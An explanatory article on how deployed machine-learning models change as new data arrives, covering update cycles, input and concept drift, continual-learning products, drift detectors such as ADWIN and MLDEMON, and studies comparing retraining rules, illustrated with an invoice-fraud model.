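# Predicting and controlling how deployed AI models change as new data arrives

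## What changes in a deployed model when new data arrives?

A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns its behaviour mostly from examples instead of following rules that someone wrote. A model is deployed when it is used for real work and people or other software act on its outputs. Businesses use deployed models to filter email, set prices, answer customers and look for fraud. Many of these models keep changing after launch because their owners retrain them on new records, adjust them in response to what users do, or attach a memory that grows with use. A model that behaved well in March may therefore behave differently in June. Engineers, safety researchers and regulators all have reason to ask how well a model's designers can predict these changes, and how well they can limit the changes they can't predict.

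### Models, weights and training

An imaginary company receives 40,000 supplier invoices a month and has enough inspectors to examine 400 of them closely. A model reads each invoice's amount, bank details and line-item wording, along with the supplier's history, and returns a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance an inspector would find something wrong. The inspectors receive the 400 invoices with the highest scores.

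The model turns an invoice into a score using a large set of numbers called weights. In a neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, each weight sets how strongly one unit's activity influences another's. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer, describes how the weights start out random and training adjusts them until inputs produce useful outputs. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) defines training as repeatedly adjusting these parameters to minimise a loss function. The aim is generalisation, which means accurate outputs on cases outside the training examples.

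A loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are on a set of examples. One common choice is cross-entropy. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of language models that keep learning, give it in this form:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)

They write it for a language model learning to answer instructions, but it carries over to invoices unchanged. There xᵢ is an invoice, yᵢ the inspector's verdict on it, θ the full set of weights, N the number of invoices, and P the probability that the model assigned to the verdict the inspector actually reached. If the inspector found a fraud and the model had given it a score of 0.9, that invoice adds about 0.1 to the sum. A score of 0.1 would have added 2.3. Training works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and then moves each weight a little in the direction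 that lowers it:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

The gradient, ∇L, collects those directions, and the learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. An update to a deployed model is any change to its weights made with new data, usually by repeating this operation on different examples.

Designers choose the objective (which mistakes the loss counts, and how heavily), the architecture (how the weights connect), the data pipeline (which examples get in, with which labels) and the update rule (the formula above or a variant, with its step size and schedule). The rest depends on the data and on chance, since the starting weights are random and the order of the examples usually is too. The invoice team can decide that a missed fraud should count ten times as much as a false alarm, but the model learns from the records that a round total from a supplier less than sixty days old should score 0.8. Different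 records would have produced a different number from the same code.

The word "heuristic" can be confusing because people use it both for what a model learns and for how engineers run it. A learned heuristic is a regularity stored in the model's weights, such as a link between new suppliers, round totals and trouble. No one wrote it, and no one may know it is there. An operating heuristic is a rule of thumb that engineers follow, such as retraining every month or going back to the old version if false alarms double. Any update to the model can shift its learned heuristics, while operating heuristics change only when a person edits them. Finding out which learned heuristics a model currently relies on requires experiments on the model.

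### One turn of the update cycle

Suppose the invoice team releases a new version of its model every month. The system first logs each invoice, its score, the model version that produced the score, and what happened afterwards. Without the version number, nobody can later work out which version led to which decision.

The labels arrive next, when inspectors record a verdict on each of the 400 invoices they examined. The other 39,600 have no label, except for a few that get one months later, when an auditor finds a problem or a supplier complains. Labels are therefore scarcest among invoices with low scores, where any missed fraud would be.

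Then the team selects what to train on. A model trained on the whole archive is stable but slow to reflect anything new, while one trained on only the last three months reflects new data quickly but is less stable. Afdideh and colleagues place the options on a scale from batch retraining on the full archive, through a moving window of recent data, to online learning and continual learning. Online learning adjusts the model as each example or small batch comes in. Continual learning is meant to take in a sequence of new data while keeping what the model learned earlier.

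Training can start from new random weights or from the current ones. Training the current weights further on a smaller, more specific dataset is called fine-tuning, and for a large model it takes much less computation than starting over. The resulting model is a candidate, and it must pass a release gate before it replaces the deployed one. The gate is a set of tests on labelled invoices that the team kept out of training. A careful team checks the overall result and also slices of the workload, such as new suppliers or invoices in foreign currency, because gains on some invoices can hide losses on others. If the candidate passes, the team deploys it, perhaps to a tenth of the invoices at first, and keeps the old version ready for a rollback.

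Commercial products follow a similar loop. Datawizz (2026), a company that sells tools for specialised language models, describes a version for customer support. Staff edits to suggested replies become examples of better and worse answers, and a reopened ticket counts as a failure. Updates must pass tests against current traffic before a staged release. The company lists noisy signals, regressions and overfitting to recent traffic among the known failure modes of such loops. An overfitted model fits the quirks of the last few weeks so closely that it gets worse at everything else.

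### Four ways for behaviour to change

Monthly retraining is only one arrangement. What designers can foresee depends heavily on which of four arrangements they are running.

In the simplest case, the world changes and the model stays fixed. A model that scores invoices gives the same invoice the same score in December as in January, and the scores match exactly if the team has also kept the surrounding software fixed. The model's accuracy can still change, either because different invoices arrive or because an inspector would now judge the same invoice differently.

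When a team retrains a deployed model in versions, the weights change all at once at known times and stay fixed in between. The team can examine each version, compare it with the previous one and decide not to release it.

Online updates change a model gradually rather than in jumps. Each time an inspector enters a verdict, the weights change slightly, so after a month the model has passed through hundreds of states that nobody examined at length. The order of the verdicts also matters because the gradient depends on the current weights, so the same 400 verdicts in a different order generally produce a different model. User feedback adds another risk. Transformer points out that if a chatbot changed its weights after every user reaction, malicious users could easily push it into racist output, and even well-meaning users would eventually erode its original training.

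In the remaining arrangement, the weights stay fixed while a stored memory grows. This is typical of AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps. An invoice agent might store a note that a certain supplier always bills twice in March and that the second bill is legitimate. It then reads the note before judging that supplier's bills, so its behaviour changes without any change to its weights. Consumer chatbots do something similar. Transformer explains that when Anthropic's Claude seems to remember a user, it is consulting a separate database of stored chat information. Without such a store, a model loses whatever it learned from examples in one conversation before the next begins, according to MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge*.

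Real systems mix these arrangements, and the boundaries between them are not sharp. Afdideh and colleagues, who sort 48 techniques for modifying an existing model, observe that retraining becomes continual learning once engineers limit how far each update may move the weights in order to protect earlier abilities. They sort the techniques partly by how long a change lasts, because permanent versions require version records and changes that accumulate require continuous monitoring.

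### Input drift and concept drift

Drift is change over time in the data a model meets. (Change in the model's own behaviour is a separate matter, behavioural drift.) Afdideh and colleagues follow the usual classification, which starts from the joint distribution of inputs and right answers. It factors into two parts:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

Here p(x) describes which cases arrive, and p(y | x) describes the right answer for a given case.

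Input drift, also called covariate shift, is a change in p(x) alone. Suppose the company opens a branch abroad, and the share of foreign invoices rises from 10 to 40 per cent. If the model is right on 98 per cent of domestic invoices and 80 per cent of foreign ones, its average accuracy falls from 96.2 to 90.8 per cent, even though its weights and the criteria for a suspicious invoice have not changed.

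Concept drift is a change in p(y | x). Suppose a company requires a director's signature on any payment above $10,000, and dishonest suppliers have been billing $9,900 to stay under the limit. The model has learned to flag invoices just below $10,000. If the company raises the limit to $25,000, the model will flag invoices for $9,900 that are now ordinary and miss invoices for $24,800 that should be checked. Training it on more data from before the change would reinforce these errors.

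Software can often detect input drift, a shift in the mix of invoices, without labels because the shift shows up in the invoices themselves. Concept drift, a shift in the right answers, usually can't be detected until someone supplies new verdicts, which are slow and expensive to collect. For large general-purpose models, Afdideh and colleagues add "prompt drift", a change in how users phrase and use their requests, and "alignment drift", in which safety or cultural standards change but the model's behaviour does not. Prompt drift is largely input drift. Alignment drift resembles concept drift, except that the right answer changes because people have revised their standards. The same can happen to the invoice model when a new head of audit tells inspectors to ignore missing purchase-order numbers.

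Either kind of drift can be abrupt, gradual or recurring. The new signature limit is an abrupt change because it takes effect on a single Monday morning. Drift is gradual if a change of bank details, once a strong warning sign, becomes less telling over two years as honest suppliers move to online banks. Drift is recurring when odd amounts surge every December, as departments spend what is left of their budgets, and subside every January. The pattern affects how a team should use its old records. After an abrupt change in the right answers, the old records on that point are misleading. When drift recurs, old records are the best guide available, and a team that trains only on the last three months will enter December without the previous December's data.

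### What a prediction could be about

A model that is updated repeatedly passes through a sequence of states, called its trajectory. Whether designers can predict the trajectory depends on how the model is described, and there are at least three ways to describe it.

Average accuracy is the easiest to predict because errors in predicting individual cases partly cancel out. A team that knows the model's accuracy on each type of invoice can estimate the average for any mix of types, as in the calculation for the foreign branch.

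Changes in particular behaviours are harder to predict than changes in average accuracy. A supplier may want to know whether next month's model will delay its payments, and an auditor may want to know whether it will start to flag every small foreign firm, but neither can infer much from average accuracy. Suppose two versions classify the same 10,000 invoices and each is right on 97 per cent, so each makes 300 mistakes. The versions agree on every invoice if they make the same mistakes, but disagree on 600 if their mistakes fall on entirely different invoices. A release gate that checks only overall accuracy would register no change in either case.

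The weights are the most detailed description of what changes, but for most purposes they are the least useful. A computer can recompute an update from the starting weights, the code, the random choices and the exact data in order, apart from small hardware effects. But this only replays the update, because it requires data that has already arrived. Even with a list of several billion future weights, the auditor would learn nothing about how the model handles small foreign firms until someone ran it on some.

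The time span of a forecast matters just as much. Tomorrow's invoices will look much like today's, and the team knows which update it has scheduled. Over a year, new suppliers and new kinds of fraud will appear, and the team will probably redesign the model. A forecast combines a guess about which data will arrive with a calculation of what the update rule will do with them. A team can be good at the calculation without knowing which data will arrive. For example, it can train a copy of the model on a given batch this afternoon and check whether false alarms on foreign invoices rise.

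### Practice in 2026

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and most AI agents, still change mainly when developers release new versions. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes them as largely static after their initial deployment. Telling a chatbot that it did well, for example, does not change its weights during that session. One reason models are updated this way is that full retraining on new data is, according to Chen and colleagues, prohibitively expensive to do often. Repeated fine-tuning is cheaper but tends to damage the model's existing abilities. Developers can partly remedy this by mixing old data with new or by using low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights on top of a frozen base model. Google lets customers adjust its Gemini models with low-rank adaptation, according to Transformer.

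Owners also have a positive reason to keep weights fixed. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, argues that modern AI relies on static weights to build trust and that a continuously learning model might behave differently for different users. "If it worked yesterday, it should work today," he says. He is right about a repeated input, but the rule fails for a whole workload once the inputs drift, even if the weights stay fixed.

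Some firms now sell much shorter retraining cycles. The best documented is the start-up Trajectory. Chowdhry (2026), in *Trajectory Raises $15 Million To Build A Platform For Continual Learning*, reported on its launch funding in May 2026 and its plan to train agents on what happens in customers' products, including users' corrections, retries and edits. According to MediaPost's *Former Apple, Google Researchers Discover AI's Learning Loop*, models on the platform are retrained every week, and the company aims to do this every hour or after every interaction. Weekly retraining still produces separate versions. Updating after every interaction would be online updating, and would leave no time for a release gate between changes. The maker of the coding editor Cursor already works at intervals of a few hours.

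It is harder to establish which companies actually use models whose weights change weekly. MediaPost names Clay, Harvey, Decagon and Rogo as early customers. Runloop (2026), which supplies Trajectory with isolated virtual machines for its training jobs, more than 10,000 at once at peak, adds Mercor but speaks of "partnering", which may mean only a trial. UA.News' *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round*, relaying TechCrunch in November 2026, is more specific and reports that Harvey (software for lawyers) and Rogo (software for financial analysts) already use the platform to train open-source models further. It also lists Nvidia as both a client and an investor, and reports that Trajectory is opening the platform to the public.

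Arjun Karanam, one of the founders, explained the method in *Continual Learning*, a talk published by the company's investor, Sequoia Capital. The platform records everything an agent does, including its calls to other tools and agents, and turns the records into a specification of what the agent should do. It then trains against that specification, evaluates the result and deploys it. Karanam has little trust in thumbs-up buttons because people accept an agent's work and find the damage later. He prefers edits, undos and retries, and separates those that only show something went wrong from those that also show the right result.

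The talk also covers what should go into the weights. A tool that fails for everyone is worth training on, but one user's dislike of a feature belongs in the context, the text the model reads as it works. So does a fact such as a company's removal from a stock exchange. For invoices, this rule would put a general sense of what forged bank details look like into the weights, and the news that one supplier has changed its name into memory. A person can read and delete a stored note, so the choice affects control as well as accuracy. Karanam wants to solve the split as a scientific problem and then automate it, in which case designers would no longer decide case by case which kind of change a piece of feedback produces.

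Google is studying a more radical arrangement, a "sleep framework" for language models. Google Research (2026) described it in a post on 27 October 2026, based on work by Behrouz and colleagues. The framework builds on a design that *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) proposed to reduce catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills when a model trains on new tasks. In that design, the model contains a chain of blocks, each with its own update schedule. A block with a chunk size of C adds up its error signals over C steps and then changes its weights once. The larger C is, the more slowly the block's memory changes and the longer it lasts. An ordinary language model has only the two extremes, a part that responds to every new word and is wiped at the end of the session, and a part that never changes after training.

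Behrouz and colleagues add a schedule for moving information from the fast blocks to the slow ones. The model takes in new data while awake and little or none during sleep, which has two stages. In consolidation, the system activates unused parameters in a slower block and trains them to reproduce what the faster block learned, so that new knowledge does not overwrite the old. In the stage they call dreaming, the model generates synthetic practice data by combining sub-networks that would not normally work together, then trains on that data. The trade publication Search Engine Journal adds that a filter discards some of the samples before training, and that the system resets the waking phase's temporary parameters for reuse.

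In one experiment, the model learned to translate several new languages, one after another. Search Engine Journal reports that it lost almost none of its ability in the earlier languages, while a model trained with standard fine-tuning forgot them. The experiments used open Qwen models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and the new facts came from documents, not user conversations. Google announced no plan to use the method in a product. People set the training rules, and the architecture stays fixed.

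Even so, the method would change what designers have to track. Dreaming trains the weights on text that no outside source supplied, so a log of incoming data would no longer be a complete record of what shaped the model. Search Engine Journal infers from the design, not from experiments, that a model's answers on a subject could shift through rehearsal alone, with no new information about it. According to the same article, a false fact is easy to fix until the next sleep phase, while it is still in fast memory. Afterwards it is in the durable weights, and removing a single fact from those without harming the rest is still an open research problem.

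## How do teams notice drift and decide when to retrain?

A deployed model that nobody updates usually gets worse, but the speed varies so much between tasks that a team has to measure it for its own model. The team also needs a way to notice that the data have changed and a rule for how to respond.

### How quickly unattended models decay

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) made an early large measurement in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They collected 32 datasets on four subjects: the weather in Basel, waits for hospital examinations, flight delays at US airports and the closing prices of shares. They trained four standard kinds of model on each dataset, for a total of 128 pairs of model and dataset: a linear regression, a random forest (an average of many decision trees), gradient-boosted trees and a neural network.

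They then simulated 20,000 deployments. For each, they picked a random launch date, trained a model on data from the year before, and tested it on data from a random number of days after launch. They divided the mean squared error on the later data by the error at launch, and found degradation in 91 per cent of the pairs.

Some models stayed accurate for years, some declined gradually, and some failed abruptly after a long period of accuracy. On the same weather data, a neural network began to fail after about a year, while a linear regression stayed accurate. In other cases, the typical error stayed low but the spread of errors widened. A team that tracks only the average error would miss this change.

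The 91 per cent figure comes only from models that predicted quantities, such as minutes or prices. None of them sorted cases into classes, as the invoice model does, and none was a language model. Vela and colleagues also don't say how much the error had to rise before a pair counted as degraded. They left out data with abrupt changes and concluded that ageing is a separate phenomenon, which drift can trigger but can't fully explain. But slow drift remained in their data. A random forest, for example, can't predict a share price higher than any in its training data, so it will fail on a share that keeps rising, however smoothly.

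There seems to be no direct replication. Later work on other tasks also finds decay, but at very different speeds. *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024) reports that malware detectors trained in July and early August caught only 60 to 75 per cent of malware in October, while detectors trained in September caught more than 95 per cent. But in one of the two datasets, even old detectors caught over 80 per cent in a test week at the end of November, so the decline wasn't steady.

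Text models can hold up much better. *Drift Happens* (2026) tested classifiers of scientific preprints on papers from after their training period. In two of its comparisons, RoBERTa's score fell from 91.5 to 88.0 out of 100, and the newer DeBERTa-v3's fell from 92.1 to 91.2. A model's size alone does not prevent the problem. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) describes it as widespread and counts GPT-4 and Gemini among the models affected.

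In production, teams often retrain before the decay becomes serious. *LAVA* (2024) describes a model that predicts how long virtual machines in a data centre will run. Its accuracy stays stable for several months, but the model needs retraining about once a month to keep accuracy high, because new workloads arrive and old ones change.

### ADWIN, a detector that watches errors

A team can run a drift detector, a program that monitors the model and raises an alarm when something changes, instead of guessing how fast the model decays. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced one of the most popular detectors, ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing. When applied to a classifier, ADWIN reads a stream of ones and zeros, where a one marks a wrong prediction and a zero marks a correct one.

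ADWIN keeps a window of recent results. As new ones arrive, it splits the window into an older and a newer part at many points and compares the two parts' error rates. If the rates differ by more than a threshold at any split, ADWIN signals drift and drops older results. Otherwise, the window grows. The user therefore doesn't have to guess in advance whether the data change over days or months.

The threshold is

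gap > √( ln(4/d) / (2m) ), with 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of results in the two parts, and d is the false-alarm setting divided by the length of the window. The division is there because every possible cut is another chance to find a large gap by luck. The formula rests on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of bounded, independent numbers can stray from its true value by chance. Bifet and Gavaldà prove limits on both false alarms and missed changes.

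Suppose the invoice team runs ADWIN on its last 500 verdicts with a false-alarm setting of 0.002. When ADWIN compares the first 250 verdicts with the last 250, it raises an alarm only if their error rates differ by at least about 23.5 percentage points. Here 1/m is 2/250, so m is 125, and d is 0.002/500, or 0.000004. That makes 4/d one million, and its natural logarithm is about 13.8. Dividing by 2m, or 250, gives 0.055, and the square root of that is about 0.235.

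A big sudden change easily exceeds that threshold. If the error rate jumps from 10 to 40 per cent one Monday, ADWIN should react after about 95 more verdicts, roughly a week's work for the inspectors. But if the error rate climbs evenly from 10 to 30 per cent over the same 500 verdicts, the two parts of the window differ by only 10 points wherever ADWIN cuts it, so it raises no alarm while the error rate triples. ADWIN can detect a smaller gap with a longer window, but the company gets only 400 verdicts a month. To detect a gap of 5 points between two equal halves, ADWIN needs about 13,700 verdicts, which is nearly three years of inspections.

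The company's inspectors see only the highest-scoring invoices, so their verdicts almost never reveal a missed fraud, and ADWIN can't detect a change in errors that nobody records. The team would have to use some of its 400 inspections on randomly chosen invoices to measure the model's error on the whole workload.

### What a detector can see without labels

Labeling new data is expensive, so many teams use detectors that don't need labels. These compare the model's recent inputs or confidence scores with those from an earlier period. A common tool is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

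Such a detector can detect input drift but not concept drift, because the right answers can't be worked out from unlabelled invoices alone. If the company raises its signature limit on a Monday, that day's invoices look just like the previous Friday's, so any calculation on them alone gives the same result whether or not the rule has changed. The model is wrong from that Monday on, though the detector may react weeks later, once dishonest suppliers adjust their amounts.

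Ginart, Zhang and Zou (2021) make this point in *MLDEMON*. They add that label-free detectors can also miss input drift, because an input with hundreds of fields can change in more ways than the available samples reveal. They conclude that a shift in the inputs is neither necessary nor sufficient for a loss of accuracy. For example, the new foreign branch would set off an alarm even if the model handled foreign invoices well.

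MLDEMON, a monitoring system by Ginart and colleagues, uses the label-free detector but doesn't depend on it. An existing method asks experts for labels only when the detector raises an alarm. Ginart and colleagues prove that this method can't give any useful worst-case guarantee, because if the detector never raises an alarm, nobody ever checks. MLDEMON ranks each new anomaly score against all earlier ones and asks for labels more often when the score is unusually high. It also sets a maximum gap between checks, based on how much the data is assumed to be able to change from one case to the next. If accuracy can move only slightly per case, an old estimate goes out of date at a known maximum rate. On eight data streams, MLDEMON balanced accurate monitoring against the number of labels needed better than either the alarm-based method or checks at fixed intervals.

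### Testing for harm

A change in the data matters to the invoice team only if it makes the model noticeably worse. In 2022 Podkopaev and Ramdas proposed a test for this, which Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. The team first chooses how much extra error it will tolerate, say 2 percentage points. It measures the model's error on labelled cases from before launch and adds a margin for sampling luck, which gives an upper limit, U₀, on the true starting error. After launch it keeps a running average of the error and subtracts another margin, which gives a lower limit, Lₜ. The alarm goes off when

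Lₜ > U₀ + tolerance

With 2,000 labelled invoices from before launch and a 2.5 per cent risk of error, the first margin is √(ln(40)/4,000), or about 3 percentage points.

The second margin is harder to construct because it has to hold whenever the team might look. A team that ran an ordinary test every week, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, would have a 93 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year if the weeks were independent. The sequential test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the model runs, to the sum of the two risks the team accepted. It requires no assumption about how the data shift, and it ignores harmless shifts, while ADWIN signals a large enough change in either direction.

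The test is slow to detect sudden drift because it averages over the whole time since launch. Suppose the invoice model's error rate is 5 per cent for a year and then doubles overnight. The running average takes another eight months to reach 7 per cent, even before the team allows for the margins. Restarting the test with each monthly version would fix this, but each test would then have only a few hundred verdicts.

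Newer versions try to get more out of few labels. Zhang and colleagues let a second model label the cases that no person has checked, and then correct for its mistakes. In the simplest form,

estimated error = error on unchecked cases according to the machine labels + (true error on checked cases − error on checked cases according to the machine labels)

Suppose the machine labels put the invoice model's error rate at 4 per cent on the unchecked invoices. On a random sample that inspectors checked, the machine labels put it at 3 per cent and the inspectors' verdicts put it at 5. The machine labels underestimate the error rate by 2 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the unchecked invoices is 6 per cent. This correction is right on average however inaccurate the second model is, and the limit on false alarms still holds. In trials on images, telecommunications signals and language-model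 answers graded by another language model, the method monitored more accurately and raised alarms sooner than earlier tests.

Zhang and colleagues always require some human labels. Some versions need none, but they assume that the deployed model's scores are calibrated, meaning that 80 per cent of invoices scored 0.8 turn out bad. Calibration is hard to check without labels, and drift may break it. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) applies the same kind of test to models that adapt while deployed.

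### The Window Dilemma

*The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) argues that drift detection is ill-posed, meaning that it has no well-defined answer that anyone can check. Nearly all detectors compare one stretch of data with another. If the data are changing, each stretch mixes several states of the world, and the mixture depends on where the detector divides the data.

In the paper's example, the mean of a quantity rises from 0 to about 10 over 100 time steps. If a detector cuts the period in half, it compares two averages that are about 5 apart, although the start and the end differ by about 10. If it cuts close to the start, the first average represents the start well, but the second mixes together everything that came after. The dilemma in the paper's title is that choosing the right cut requires knowing how the data are changing, which is what the detector is supposed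 to find out.

The argument that drift detection is ill-posed rests mainly on the difficulty of verifying detectors. Nobody knows exactly when drift occurred in real data, so researchers test detectors on artificial data or check whether a model with a detector is more accurate than one without. Gower-Winter and colleagues call the second test a fallacy, because a detector that raises frequent alarms makes its model retrain often, and frequent retraining on fresh data helps whether or not the alarms were right. They add that a detector that reports only whether drift occurred gives a team little information about what changed or what to do.

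They tested the practical side on 11 real or partly real data streams, with between 1,600 and 581,012 cases each. They paired four detectors, one of them in two variants, with two simple classifiers. They compared these with classifiers that retrained from scratch at fixed intervals, more advanced online learners, and ordinary random forests that did not check for drift. One forest trained only on the first 100 cases, a second retrained at intervals on recent data, and a third retrained at intervals on all the data so far.

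The choice of classifier mattered more than the presence of a detector. Ranked by accuracy on each stream, the forest retrained on all the data had a median rank of 3, and the one retrained on recent data had a median rank of 4. The best pairings of a detector with a simple classifier had a median rank of 9. The forest that was never retrained had a median rank of 14, so updating helped. Of the three advanced online learners, one had a median rank of 11, and the other two did about as well as the retrained forests, but those two could learn from every case. When Gower-Winter and colleagues delayed their labels and updated them in batches, as with the forests, one of the two retrained forests beat both on all 11 streams.

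The same results also offer some support for detectors. The Adaptive Random Forest, which uses detectors to decide when to replace failing trees, had the best median rank, 2. Among the simple decision trees, every version with a detector ranked better than the version that restarted on a schedule. On both insect-sensor streams, which contain known changes, the forest that kept all its data did worse than the forest with recent data, so discarding old data at the right moment has some value. All the methods ran with default settings, while a company would tune its detector.

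The verification argument has limits too. Even if nobody can confirm that a particular alarm was right, a mathematical bound on false alarms still holds if its assumptions do. A test for harm avoids much of the difficulty because it only checks whether the error has exceeded a tolerance, which teams can verify with later labels. It doesn't have to identify when the world changed.

Retraining on everything also costs money and uses electricity. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues, 2025) studied models that predict failures of disks and computing jobs. Retraining only when a drift detector raised an alarm used up to 40 per cent less energy than retraining on a fixed schedule, provided the detector was reliable. Training on recent data instead of the full archive cut energy use by up to 25 per cent.

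Gower-Winter and colleagues say that drift detection isn't pointless, but that its current purpose is misplaced. Their evidence is strongest against using an alarm to trigger retraining automatically. It is much weaker against using an alarm to prompt a person to look at the data. That person might discover that the signature limit has changed.

### Schedules, thresholds, alarms and online updates

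Teams need a retraining rule even if they can't settle on a definition of drift. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared three common rules with a baseline of never retraining, using 3,933 simulated runs. The rules were to retrain on a fixed schedule, when the recent error rate passes a threshold, or when the drift detector ADWIN raises an alarm.

Each run had a budget of 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. Each new model took time to train and deploy, and the old one stayed in service until then. Dasari ran every rule both with the weights fixed between retrainings and with a small online update after every case. The data were an artificial stream of 10,000 cases, records of network traffic with and without attacks, and records of loans that borrowers repaid or didn't. The drift was abrupt, gradual or recurring.

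When models updated online, the choice of retraining rule made almost no difference. Such models adjust slightly after each case, so they have already adapted by the time they are fully retrained. On the artificial stream, accuracy after the drift was between 77.1 and 77.4 per cent under all the rules, and the models that never retrained were the most accurate. Dasari compared rules 54 times across the three datasets and found no difference big enough to matter by a standard set in advance.

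With fixed weights, 44 of the 54 comparisons showed a difference that mattered. Models that never retrained fell to 50.5 per cent on the artificial stream, 28.7 per cent on network traffic and 48.9 per cent on loans. Retraining on a fixed schedule gave the best result on each dataset, at 65.8, 84.4 and 70.4 per cent respectively. The table shows the results for the artificial stream by type of drift.

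| Rule (weights fixed between retrainings) | Accuracy after abrupt drift | After gradual drift | After recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN alarm | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule beat both reactive rules on abrupt and gradual drift, the cases people design reactive rules for. The reactive rules did better on recurring drift because they could respond shortly after each switch, while the schedule retrained at the right moment only by chance. That lead was too small to be statistically reliable.

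The error threshold failed because it triggered retraining too early. When retraining was fast, it used up every allowed retraining before the drift arrived. The settings partly explain this. Before the drift, the model was wrong on about 23.8 per cent of cases, and the rule retrained it when the error rate over the last 200 cases passed 27 per cent. Chance alone moves a rate over 200 cases up or down by about 3 points, so ordinary noise was often enough to trigger retraining. Dasari had tried five thresholds and chosen this one by a fixed procedure, but the same setting behaved in opposite ways on different random versions of the stream. In an early set of runs with five retrainings each, the rule used all five before the drift on two versions and all five after it on a third.

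When retraining was slow, this rule's accuracy after abrupt drift rose from 49.3 to 71.7 per cent, because it could not start a new retraining while another was under way and so did not waste the whole budget.

ADWIN had the opposite problem, using only 30 per cent of its budget with fixed weights and gradual drift. This follows from the formula for its threshold. The gradual drift raised the error by about 27 points over 1,000 cases, but ADWIN's window held only 500. A window in the middle of the transition would contain about half the rise, and its two halves would differ by around 7 points, far less than the 23.5 the formula requires for an even split. Abrupt drift produced the full gap of about 27 points, just enough to cross the threshold, and ADWIN caught it on some versions of the stream but missed it on others.

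A schedule can also fail because its retrainings are too close together. In one setting, retraining was planned every 500 cases, but 520 cases arrived in the time it took to train and deploy each model. Every second retraining was therefore skipped, and only about 10 of the planned 20 took place. A team can avoid this by checking that its interval is longer than the time a new model needs to go live.

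Dasari had also planned to compare retraining rules on a public dataset of 590,000 card transactions, of which 3.5 per cent were fraudulent. By a strict statistical test, 190 of the 428 input fields shifted between the first half of the data and the second, but accuracy didn't fall consistently, so the dataset was unsuitable. A team with a label-free detector on those fields would have received many alarms about changes that did little harm. Monitoring errors worked no better, since in 51 of 54 trial configurations ADWIN used its whole budget on false alarms before the drift was supposed to start. Dasari attributes this to the rarity of fraud, which makes the stream of errors volatile. The invoice model would probably have the same problem, since most invoices are legitimate.

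Two other datasets also failed the screening, and only the network and loan data passed. Dasari then added artificial drift to both. The results therefore show which rule works best when harmful drift occurs, but give little evidence of how often it occurs. They also depend on the budget, because a rule that reacts too often does far less damage if false alarms use none of it.

The biggest limits are that every model was a simple linear classifier and that each received the correct label immediately after every prediction. Dasari warns that deep networks may behave differently. The invoice company waits months to hear about a missed fraud, if it ever does, and an online update can't use a label that hasn't arrived. Online updates also reduce control, because they leave no finished version for a release gate to test. On the loan data they gained only about one percentage point over a fixed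 schedule, and a careful team might give that up to be able to test each version before release.

### Retrain, alert or roll back

The only response in the rules so far is to retrain, which is sometimes wrong. Suppose a software fault makes the invoice amounts arrive in cents instead of dollars. The errors jump and a detector raises an alarm, but retraining would teach the model to expect the fault. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can also alert a person or go back to the model's previous version.

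When a detector flags drift, their system retrains the model only if at least 70 per cent of the cases in the training window have labels and accuracy has dropped by a set amount, normally 5 percentage points. Otherwise, it alerts someone and keeps the current model. A retrained model first handles a fifth of incoming cases and then all of them, while the system keeps the old model as a backup. If the new model does clearly worse, or if the inputs look corrupted, the system switches back to the old one.

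Sadeghian and colleagues tested it on 13 data streams, eight real and five they altered to contain known problems. They scored each method by its number of correct predictions minus its costs. The key setting was the cost of one retraining, measured in wrong predictions. If retraining costs $2,000 in staff time and a wrongly handled invoice costs the company $20, the setting is 100.

They had predicted that the system would win overall, but it didn't. When a retraining counted the same as one wrong prediction, the best scores on every stream went to simpler methods that retrained often. When a retraining counted as more wrong predictions, the system beat all three alternatives (scheduled retraining, alarm-triggered retraining and no retraining) on four streams, but only within a certain range. That range was 41 to 1,013 wrong predictions per retraining on one stream and 237 to 961 on another.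 Below the range, retraining more often worked better, and above it, not retraining at all worked best. The imaginary company's figure of 100 falls inside the first range but below the second.

A simpler method also did well. It retrained after an alarm only if the expected gain in accuracy outweighed a penalty for retraining. When that penalty was equivalent to 10 wrong predictions or fewer, this method beat the full system on 10 of the 13 streams. At higher penalties, the best method varied by stream.

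The system did avoid unnecessary retraining. Over 30 runs on one stream with a single abrupt change, it retrained 60 times before the change, compared with 510 times for alarm-triggered retraining. Some of those early retrainings may have been useful, since the underlying data also drifted independently of that change. On most of the altered streams, the system still scored worse when retraining required few resources.

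Replacing a model cautiously also takes time. With the standard settings, the system needs 1,890 labelled cases to retrain, another 1,500 for the first stage of the trial, because only a fifth of them go to the new model, and 600 for the second stage. At 400 labelled cases a month, the invoice company would need about ten months to replace its model once. Sadeghian and colleagues had predicted that the system would perform poorly wherever the data changed again before a cycle was complete. The results mostly matched this prediction, although one of them reversed with a different type of classifier.

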